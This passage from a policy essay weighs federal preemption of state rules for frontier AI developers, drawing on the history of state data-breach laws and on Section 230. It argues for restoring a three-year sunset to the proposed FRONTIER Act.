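If Congress never agrees, the states may each pass their own laws, as they did for data breaches. California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003. In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold people's records to criminals posing as businesses, a fraud it had discovered the previous fall. About 163,000 people were affected. The company first notified only Californians, as their law required, and told everyone else after other states' attorneys general objected. Dozens of states then passed their own laws, and by 2018 all 50 had one.

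Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a general federal law on data breach notification since 2005, and none has passed. Nearly everyone agreed that companies should tell people about a breach, but businesses wanted a federal standard that states could not exceed. In 2015 the attorneys general of 47 states and territories urged Congress not to override their laws. Companies have coped by keeping charts of the 50 states' deadlines and definitions, and often follow the strictest. Frontier developers could probably cope with differing disclosure rules too. The comparison with breach laws no longer holds if states regulate the model itself, because a company can send different letters to customers in Ohio and Oregon but can't easily give them differently trained models.

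Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for other people's posts, shows the opposite danger. Congress acted early, a year after a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher, and it barred state claims "inconsistent with" the new rule. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the law protects a company even if it is slow to remove a false post after being told about it. States have had little room to set different rules since, and Congress has cut back the protection significantly only once, for sex trafficking in 2018.

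That single rule helped online companies grow without defending different standards in every state. It also removed state liability while imposing almost no federal duties. The FRONTIER Act would at least replace the state laws it displaced with federal duties, but like Section 230 it has no end date. If those duties became outdated, companies would have little reason to help Congress revise them. The June draft's three-year limit would have forced Congress to revisit the law. That limit seems worth restoring because the technology changes so quickly, provided that state law applies again by the time the federal duties end.
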